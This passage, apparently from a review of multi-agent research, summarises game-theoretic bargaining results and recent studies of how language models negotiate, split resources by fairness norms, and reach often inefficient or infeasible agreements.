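Agents might still find a common rule on their own. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that agents reasoning separately are more likely to arrive at solutions that economists have already found. Self-interest can lead agents to one of these solutions even if they don't agree about fairness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a bargaining game in which players take turns making offers and each delay reduces the value of what they receive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player who makes the first offer gets about 53% of a sum that both value equally. As the players become more patient, the division approaches the Nash solution. But they must follow the same procedure and know each other's payoffs for this result to hold.

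Recent experiments test how well language models bargain, but not whether they can reconcile rival fairness rules. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that use Bayesian reasoning in the same game. People made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and the Bayesian agents often refused. Total gains could be similar despite these differences, so a good average result does not guarantee that two agents bargain by the same norms.

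*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that more capable models achieved more of the possible gains when information was private, and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. But *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that although models easily reached agreements in 160 trading tasks, the agreements were usually not good. Claude's agreements were close to the highest possible total gain in 21.2% of tasks, and both efficient and fair in only 8.5%. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 were 14.5% and 8.1%.

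An equal split is easy to agree on, but it can waste resources when agents need different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two models shared resources for projects with different requirements. They asked for equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of these rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The models could have done better by asking each other what their projects needed.

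Discussing a stated principle doesn't guarantee a workable plan either. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes two agents that debated how to allocate hospital resources under a utilitarian framework. By the second round they had agreed on intensive care, ventilators and surgery, but they allocated more of another resource than was available. Neither agent corrected this in the final round.
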